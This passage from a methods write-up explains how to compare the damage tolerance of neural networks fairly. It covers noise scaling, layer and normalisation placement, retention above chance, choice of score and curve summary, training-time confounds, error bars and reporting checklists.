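The remedy is to count the units in each network whose activations vary across the test images, and to state the dose as a share of those. A unit that never varies may be stuck at a nonzero value, such as 0.9. Setting it to zero then changes the input to the next layer, even though the unit carried no information about the image, whereas setting it to its mean changes nothing.

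### Noise relative to what?

Noise can have a fixed size, or a size proportional to the spread of a layer's or a unit's activations. Take two invented networks that each add up the contributions of two units. In the even network, both units have a standard deviation (SD) of 1 and an output weight of 1. In the uneven network, one unit has an SD of 10 and a weight of 0.1, and the other has an SD of 0.1 and a weight of 10. Every unit contributes equally to the score. The table gives the SD of the resulting error in the score, taking the layer's spread as the root mean square of its units' SDs:

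| Noise added to each unit | Even network | Uneven network |
|---|---|---|
| SD of 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| 10% of the layer's spread | 0.14 | 7.1 |
| 10% of the unit's own spread | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The two networks appear equally robust only when the noise is scaled to each unit. Scaling it to the whole layer corrects for a difference in overall activation size but not for variation in size from unit to unit, and here it makes the comparison worse than fixed noise does.

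Ordinary training methods can produce large differences in scale. In *AL2*, El Helou, Dümbgen and Süsstrunk (2020) penalised large activations in the last layer before the classifier. After 100 epochs, their measure of the activations' size was 3.20 in an ordinary network and 0.0024 in one trained with the penalty. Noise of a fixed size that is too weak to affect the ordinary network could overwhelm the activations in the other. *AL2* compared the networks by silencing units, which avoids this problem because rescaling a unit doesn't change the effect of setting it to zero.

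Fixed noise is still the right choice when the noise has a known physical size, as on a particular chip, because a network with larger activations will work better on that chip. Reporting results for both fixed noise and noise scaled to the activations shows how much of that network's advantage comes from the size of its activations.

### Where the damage enters

Damage tends to do more harm in early layers than in late ones. Morcos and colleagues found this in all three of their networks when they silenced single units, and Maksimov and colleagues found it when they added noise. Comparing an early layer of one model with a late layer of another therefore confuses the effect of layer position with a difference in robustness. If two networks have different numbers of layers, it is best to test every layer, since the third layer may be near the output of one network and near the input of the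 other.

The layer that receives the noise can also change which kind of noise gives the highest accuracy. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* compares three kinds of hidden noise in networks classifying manipulated images: equal and independent noise on every unit, independent noise with a separate size for each unit, and noise correlated between units. At one strength of manipulation, these gave accuracies of 0.50, 0.56 and 0.49 respectively when added to the first layer. At the same strength, correlated noise gave the highest accuracy when the noise was added to the second layer.

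In a convolutional network, a "unit" can be a whole feature map or a single position within one. Suppose a layer has 100 maps of 8 × 8 positions. Silencing half of the maps removes 50 of them completely. Silencing a random half of the 6,400 positions leaves about half of nearly every map and almost certainly removes no map completely. If neighbouring positions carry similar information, the network may tolerate the loss of scattered positions but not the loss of whole maps. Casper and colleagues silenced positions and Morcos and colleagues silenced maps, so their curves aren't comparable even at the same percentage.

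Whether a unit is a single position or a whole map also determines which layers take most of the damage when a researcher picks units from the whole network. Suppose an early layer has 64 maps of 32 × 32 positions and a late layer has 512 maps of 4 × 4. On average, eight ninths of randomly picked positions will be in the early layer, compared with one ninth of randomly picked maps.

The same damage can have different effects before and after a normalisation step. Batch normalisation subtracts a stored mean from each unit's summed input and divides by a stored SD. If the stored SD is 5, noise of SD 1 added before this step has an SD of only 0.2 after it. Silencing a unit before normalisation can activate it instead. If the unit's stored mean is −10, setting its summed input to zero gives (0 + 10)/5 = 2 after normalisation. A ReLU leaves this value unchanged, so the "silenced" unit is strongly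 active for every image. Setting the activation to zero after the ReLU avoids this, and works in models with or without normalisation.

The same replacement value may suit one model better than another. Amjad and colleagues could not generally reproduce the finding that setting silenced units to their mean activation does more harm than setting them to zero. The result seemed to depend on the activation function, the regularisation used in training and the order in which they silenced the units. In some networks trained with a penalty on large weights, the mean did less harm.

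### Accuracy above chance

Suppose damage lowers a model's accuracy from 95% to 70%. Retention, the share of above-chance accuracy that survives, depends on the number of classes:

ten classes: (0.70 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.71

two classes: (0.70 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.44

The same 25-point fall therefore leaves the ten-class model with most of its accuracy above the floor and the two-class model with less than half. These figures assume equally common classes. If 80% of the test images belonged to one class, always naming that class would raise the floor to 80%.

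Retention and accuracy can rank two models differently. On a ten-class task, suppose one falls from 95% to 80% and the other from 80% to 70%. Their retentions are 0.82 and 0.86, so the second loses a smaller share of its above-chance accuracy, but the first is still more accurate after the damage. An engineer choosing a model to deploy would prefer the first. Someone studying how damage affects a network would also want the retentions.

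Retention is unreliable for a model that was barely better than chance before the damage. If accuracy on a ten-class task falls from 14% to 12%, retention is 0.5, but a two-point measurement error could have produced the whole fall.

### What each score can miss

Different scores respond to different effects of the same damage:

| Score | What it registers | How it can distort a comparison |
|---|---|---|
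| Accuracy | Correct answers lost, less wrong answers corrected | It misses margins that shrink without reaching zero |
| Unchanged labels | Every change of answer, right or wrong | A useless model that always gives the same answer scores 100% |
| Loss | The probability given to the correct class | An overconfident model has a higher loss for the same errors |
| Margin | The correct class's lead over its strongest rival | It grows when all scores are multiplied by the same number |
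| Accuracy per class | Damage to particular classes | The worst of many classes may look bad by chance |

Suppose two models each classify 90 of 100 images correctly before damage and 88 after it. The first gets two images wrong that it had right, and its other labels stay the same. The second gets seven wrong that it had right and five right that it had wrong, and its other labels stay the same. Their accuracies are equal, but the first model keeps 98% of its labels and the second keeps 88%.

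Accuracy for each class is also worth recording, because *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that some units were important for most classes and others for only a few.

Margins, the gaps between a model's two highest scores, must be put on a common scale before they can be compared between models. In small convolutional networks trained on MNIST, Cohen and Gilmore found that the median margin on correctly classified images was 24.6 for plain networks and 9.5 for those with lateral inhibition. They then applied temperature scaling, which divides each network's scores by a number chosen to match its confidence to its accuracy as closely as possible. The median margins became 9.4 and 8.2, so most of the plain networks' apparent advantage came from overconfidence.

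### Two ways to summarise a damage curve

Researchers often reduce a damage curve to a single number, and the choice of number can decide the ranking. The area under the curve is the average score over the whole range of doses. Another option is the dose at which retention falls to half. Here are two invented networks whose curves cross:

| Share silenced | Retention, network A | Retention, network B |
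|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| **Area under the curve** | **0.46** | **0.42** |
| **Dose that halves retention** | **30%** | **44%** |

Network A has the larger area because it keeps some of its ability under heavy damage, while network B has the higher threshold because it performs better under light damage. If a system is unlikely to lose more than 40% of its units, network B is the better choice, even though its area is smaller.

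Morcos and colleagues used the area under the curve, while Casper and colleagues used a threshold of 20% changed labels. Casper and colleagues also found similar trends with thresholds of up to 50%. Checking several thresholds is useful, but plotting the full curve is better.

A raw area also depends on how accurate the undamaged model was. If the area is the average accuracy over all doses, average retention is

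(area − chance) / (undamaged accuracy − chance)

For noise, the area under the accuracy curve also depends on the strongest level tested. Silencing ends at 100% of the units, but noise can always get stronger. Cohen and Gilmore compared small networks on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, by adding noise to the images. Over the five standard noise levels, lateral inhibition raised accuracy by only 0.1 points. When they included four stronger levels, lateral inhibition lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on average, with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 1.9.

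### Accuracy and training time

Two models may differ in robustness because one has trained for longer. Researchers can match models by undamaged accuracy or by training time, and Cohen and Gilmore found that the two approaches can give opposite answers. They again added noise to the images, so their experiment did not test tolerance of hidden noise, but the same problem would arise in any comparison of models that learn at different speeds.

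Researchers trained networks with two hidden layers on four datasets of small images, with and without lateral inhibition. In one comparison, they trained both types to the same target accuracy on each dataset. The networks with lateral inhibition were more robust on three datasets and about as robust as the plain networks on the fourth, EMNIST.

In another experiment, Cohen and Gilmore trained a plain network and a network with lateral inhibition on each dataset for 500 epochs, saving copies along the way. The plain network generally became more robust with training. On MNIST, its average drop in accuracy under noise shrank from about 13 points to 4.5. The network with lateral inhibition became less robust. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, its average drop grew from 2.1 points to 6.2. On three of the four datasets, the network with lateral inhibition was more robust early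 in training, but the plain network had overtaken it by epoch 200 to 500. The trend was the same when they measured the drop as a fraction of above-chance accuracy.

The plain networks reached the target accuracy sooner than the lateral-inhibition networks. Matching accuracy therefore compared plain networks early in training, before they had become robust, with lateral-inhibition networks late in training. Matching training time compared both late in training. Both comparisons are valid, but the first measures robustness at equal accuracy and the second measures it after equal training. Saving copies of each network during training and plotting their robustness against their undamaged accuracy shows both.

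Training time can reverse a silencing comparison too. El Helou and colleagues trained networks with dropout on MNIST with 75% of the training labels wrong, and added their penalty on large activations to one of them. At various points in training, they silenced the last feature layer in steps of 10%. These are the networks' test accuracies and the areas under their silencing curves, in per cent:

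| Epochs | Accuracy, dropout only | Accuracy, with penalty | Area, dropout only | Area, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96.1 | 94.4 | 81.7 | 78.5 |
| 200 | 96.5 | 95.0 | 79.9 | 78.7 |
| 300 | 95.9 | 95.0 | 76.2 | 78.8 |
| 700 | 55.4 | 91.7 | 41.4 | 71.6 |

At 200 epochs, the network with only dropout had the larger area. By 300 it had the smaller area, although it was still slightly more accurate without damage. A researcher who stopped at 200 epochs would therefore have drawn the opposite conclusion from one who stopped at 300.

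The table also shows why raw areas can mislead. At 700 epochs the areas differ by 30 points, but much of that gap comes from the difference in undamaged accuracy. If the areas and accuracies come from the same images, average retention differed much less, at about 0.69 with dropout alone and 0.75 with the penalty.

Morcos and colleagues found that the area under the silencing curve began to fall when the network started to overfit, meaning that its loss on new images diverged from its loss on the training images. Training length therefore also matters when comparing experiments. The group trained their MNIST networks with dropout for 5,000 epochs and the others for 640, and the dropout networks were four times as wide as those in the main silencing experiment, so comparing the curves from these two experiments wouldn't isolate the effect of dropout.

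### Size, settings and practice

Casper and colleagues found that width alone can change how well a network tolerates silencing, so a comparison of two training methods should use networks of the same width. Comparing two designs is harder because they may use their units and connections differently. Safaai and colleagues compared branched neurons with unbranched ones on images with randomly varied brightness. With the shunting rule, the unbranched neurons did better even though most had fewer input connections. They still did better when both types had exactly 1,200 connections per neuron, but there was no clear difference when both had 6,000.

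Identical training settings don't guarantee a fair comparison either, because they may suit one model better. In the same study, the average gap between the shunting and additive rules narrowed when the researchers allowed the training settings to vary. Tuning each model separately, with the same number of attempts, guards against this.

If a model was trained with the kind of damage used in the test, such as dropout before a silencing test, its result can show whether that training works, but not whether the model tolerates damage in general. Cohen and Gilmore altered some training images to improve accuracy, but avoided alterations that overlapped with the image damage they tested.

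### Is a one-point difference real?

A model with 80% accuracy on 1,000 images has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.013, or about 1.3 percentage points.

If the accuracies before and after damage were measured on separate sets of 1,000 images, their difference would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a one-point drop could easily be due to chance.

Testing both versions on the same images makes the comparison much more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends paired comparisons for language models, and the same arithmetic applies to classifiers. If A and B are two models' results on the same images, then

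variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is large when both models find the same images easy or hard. If their results match perfectly, the variance of the difference falls to zero, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out. For a one-point drop on 1,000 images, the standard error depends on how many answers changed between right and wrong:

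| Correct only before damage | Correct only after damage | Drop | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1 point | 0.4 points |
| 60 | 50 | 1 point | 1.0 points |

The drop in the first row is about 2.7 times its standard error, so the chance selection of images is unlikely to explain it, though it could easily explain the drop in the second row. To compare the drops of two models, a researcher can calculate each image's change in each model, subtract one from the other, and use the spread of those differences to estimate the standard error.

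### Four reasons a result can vary

The result could change if the researcher used different test images, silenced different units, drew different noise or trained the network from a different random start. Error bars that cover only one of these sources of variation can be far too narrow.

Cohen and Gilmore measured several sources of variation separately. They trained five pairs of a large convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and lateral inhibition raised accuracy on noisy images by 6.3 points on average. With the networks fixed, resampling the test images gave a 95% interval of 5.9 to 6.8. But the gain ranged from 3.1 to 8.9 points across the five pairs, and the interval for differences in training was 3.4 to 9.3. In four comparisons repeated with new noise, the gain typically changed by less than 0.3 points. They therefore needed more trained networks for a more precise estimate, since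 testing more images or drawing more noise would have added little precision.

In a silencing experiment, the choice of units can matter more than the choice of noise does here, since damaged copies of one VGG-19 network differed by up to 30 points depending on which filters they had lost. Error bars from ten random silencing orders, as Morcos and colleagues used, capture this variation. Their batch normalisation experiment has 40 curves, from ten orders in each of four networks, but the sample size for differences in training is still four.

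Repeated tests on the same images don't count as tests on new images. Ten silencing runs on 1,000 images produce 10,000 answers. At 80% accuracy, treating those answers as independent would give a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, but if the runs mostly fail on the same images, the standard error is closer to 1.3 points. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, accounts for this by resampling whole groups of related results, which here would mean keeping all ten answers to an image together.

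Testing many doses also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% test is 64%. Researchers can choose a single dose or summary in advance, or they can use Holm's method, which requires the smallest of 20 p-values to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on. *evalci* applies Holm's method to every comparison made, including those a researcher might not report.

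### Why the best of three is biased

Casper and colleagues kept the largest of three estimates of how many units each network could lose. The largest of three estimates tends to exceed the average, by about 0.85 standard deviations if the estimates are normally distributed.

Reporting only the best of several results favours models whose results vary more. Suppose two networks can each lose 40% of their units on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points for one and 10 for the other. The best of three results will average 41.7% for the first and 48.5% for the second, so the second will look more tolerant even though their true averages are the same.

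The effect was probably small in their convolutional networks, because they silenced individual positions in the feature maps. With so many positions, random sets of the same size should do similar amounts of damage. The effect could have been larger in their small fully connected networks. Reporting the average and spread of all three attempts would remove the bias and take no more computing time.

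### What to report

A reader needs these details to compare a result with one from another experiment:

| Choice | What to state |
|---|---|
| Dose | The number and share of units silenced, and how many units respond to the images; for noise, its absolute size and its size relative to each unit's spread |
| Location | The layer; neurons, positions or whole maps; before or after normalisation and the activation function |
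| Method | The replacement value, and how the researchers chose and ordered the units |
| Score | Undamaged accuracy, chance accuracy, retention and the full damage curve |
| Models | Width, number of weights, training time, and any dropout or noise in training |
| Uncertainty | The number of images, unit choices, noise draws and trained networks, and which of these the error bars cover |

Matching these choices makes the measurements comparable but doesn't explain a difference between them. Four further tests can each exclude one explanation:

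| Extra test | Result | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Silence units jointly | Units that are harmless to lose alone do great damage together | None of the units was doing anything |
| Use a second replacement value | Accuracy holds where it fell before | The network needed the silenced units' signal to reach that accuracy |
| Scale noise to each unit's spread | The difference between the models remains | One model merely has smaller activations |
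| Refit the readout | Accuracy recovers | The information was available only in the silenced units |
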